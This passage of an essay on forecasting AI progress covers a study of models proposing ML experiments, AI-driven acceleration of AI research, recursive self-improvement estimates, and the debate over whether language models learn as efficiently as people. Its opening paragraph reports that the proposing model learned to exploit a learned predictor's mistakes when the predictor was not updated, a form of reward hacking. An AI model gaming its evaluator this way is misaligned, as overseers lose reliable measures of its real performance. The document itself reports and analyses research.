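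Instead, a second language model predicted how well each proposal would work, using records of real experiments. Lin's team began with 100 records and later added about 100 more by running the proposals with the highest predicted gains. Without the new records, the proposing model learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, and by the end of an extended run the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. With regular updates, it ranked 61% of pairs correctly.

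On tasks kept out of training that used ordinary next-token models, the trained model's proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The trained model also did better than GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that was absent from its training. But 39% of its proposals for next-token models still made the target model worse, compared with 70% before training.

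The study shows that an AI system can learn to choose promising experiments from about 200 real ones, but the problem of scale remains. The run with 486 million weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3 took more than 100,000 times as much. A predictor trained only on small runs has little basis for recognising an idea that helps in large ones. Lin and colleagues also tested single proposals, not whole research projects.

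### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Companies already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. In an index of its own research published in September 2026, the company reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

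AI can do a growing share of the work without speeding it up proportionally, because the remaining steps limit the overall speed. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. Chips could be another bottleneck, because having ten times as many ideas would not provide ten times as many chips to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

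The same paper estimates how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency has to rise by roughly 15% to add one point to the index. Judging by past growth rates, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. Each new point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

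The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own work is only part of what research requires. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the figure falls to about 4%. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

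The 15% threshold could also be too high, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the same research effort achieves about twice as much on a logarithmic scale, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported fourfold productivity gain would then be enough. The calculation therefore can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, and its authors expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

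Better evidence would improve forecasts of automated AI research more than better theory would. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds the existing evidence insufficient for such forecasts. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

### People learn from far less data

These forecasts assume that today's training methods can eventually produce the abilities in question. The main reason to doubt this is how much data those methods need. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would hear about 660 million words by the age of 20. The largest model that Li and colleagues trained for *DataComp-LM* read 2.6 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much, and that model is small by current standards. Perhaps people have a method of learning that AI systems lack and that more compute won't supply.

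Although people often cite "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of scaling, Sutton is sceptical of language models. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, put the objection to Amodei in his own words and said he wasn't sure they matched Sutton's view. In Patel's version, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Laboratories do build these environments, which suggests that they are scaling the wrong thing. Building one for each program also looks rather like the hand-coding of knowledge that Sutton warned against in his essay.

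Millidge draws a milder conclusion from laboratories' spending on data, which has made him expect human-level AI slightly later than before. He compares the present to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Laboratories now pay specialists for worked examples and train models on them, and he thinks this shows that the models still lack an essential ability to learn. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

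In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes predicts that a different kind of AI will replace language models. It wouldn't get its abilities from training data, and it would need very little compute to go from random weights to human-level general intelligence. Researchers could test ideas on it much faster than on language models, so he expects a sudden jump to superintelligence once someone finds the right approach.

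If Byrnes is right, forecasters can't predict when powerful AI will arrive by extrapolating the growth of compute, and a shortage of chips would hardly delay it. A small group with modest computers might build it first. In Millidge's view, by contrast, progress continues along its present path but takes longer. Evidence that people learn more efficiently than machines is therefore not enough to predict whether powerful AI will come sooner or later.

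Learning from little data also doesn't imply learning with little compute. A system might need fewer examples because it does much more computation on each one. The diffusion models that Prabhudesai's team trained on scarce text kept improving for hundreds of passes over that text, which took a lot of compute. Byrnes's prediction about compute therefore needs separate evidence, and he offers the prediction as an expectation about a system that doesn't exist yet.

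### Amodei's reply

Amodei agrees that the difference in data is real and says he doesn't fully know the explanation, but he guesses that the difference doesn't matter. He told Patel that a language model starts from random weights, while evolution has given the human brain regions that are already connected to its inputs and outputs. In his view, pretraining and RL fall somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, so comparing a training run with a childhood is unfair.

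This explains only part of the gap. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain anything like the knowledge in trillions of words. Evolution could still have given people a much better way of learning, but that is what the critics think AI lacks.

Amodei's second point is stronger. A trained model can learn quickly from the material in its context, which can be a million tokens long, without any change to its weights. He places this ability between a person's short-term and long-term learning. If it is good enough, slow training has to happen only once, and the model can then pick up each new job from a few documents and examples.

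A million tokens is about 750,000 words. An employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in that much in 25 working days. To learn from a year on the job, a model would need a context ten times as long, good notes, or some way of updating its weights. Amodei says the only obstacle to longer contexts is the difficulty of running models with them. But latent attention and similar architectural changes have reduced much of that difficulty. If learning in context is the answer to Sutton, architecture may matter more in future than Amodei's list of factors suggests.

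Patel asked why labs build so many RL environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to teach every skill separately. Broad pretraining had let GPT-2 continue patterns it had never seen, such as estimating house prices from a list of sizes and prices, and he expects broad RL to have a similar effect. This is plausible, but heavy spending on environments fits both his view and Sutton's, so the more useful evidence is how much training each additional skill requires.

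Automated research could also find the missing method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers it possible that a system built to improve benchmark scores will discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep updating their weights while in use. The paper also considers it plausible that such systems will be good at small optimizations and poor at breakthroughs. In the first case, AI could spread to new kinds of work faster than forecasters expect, even if they predict the growth of compute correctly.

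### Evidence that would favour each side

A direct test would use an office program that nobody has seen. Researchers would give people and models the same manual and the same number of practice tasks, then measure how quickly each group improved. They would repeat this with several generations of models trained in the same way on increasing amounts of compute, and design a new program each time so that no model had practised on it. If the models' disadvantage shrank steadily, Amodei would have good evidence that scale is enough. If it stayed the same while their scores on familiar tasks rose, the critics would have good evidence that scale is not enough.

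Laboratories could also publish how many environments they need for each new skill. On Amodei's account, that number should fall as training becomes broader. If a model needs as much special training for the thousandth office program as for the tenth, the comparison with expert systems will look apt. Long jobs are another test, because an employee usually gets better over months. A model that stops improving once its context is full lacks something that matters for most work.

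A slowdown in compute growth would test the forecasts. If time horizons then grew proportionally more slowly, that would support the rule of Whitfill and colleagues. If they kept growing at the old rate, either compute matters less than most forecasters think or automated research made up the difference. Neither result would provide much evidence about Byrnes's prediction. The evidence for that would be a small system that learned unfamiliar tasks as quickly as a person does, after training on ordinary computers with little data.
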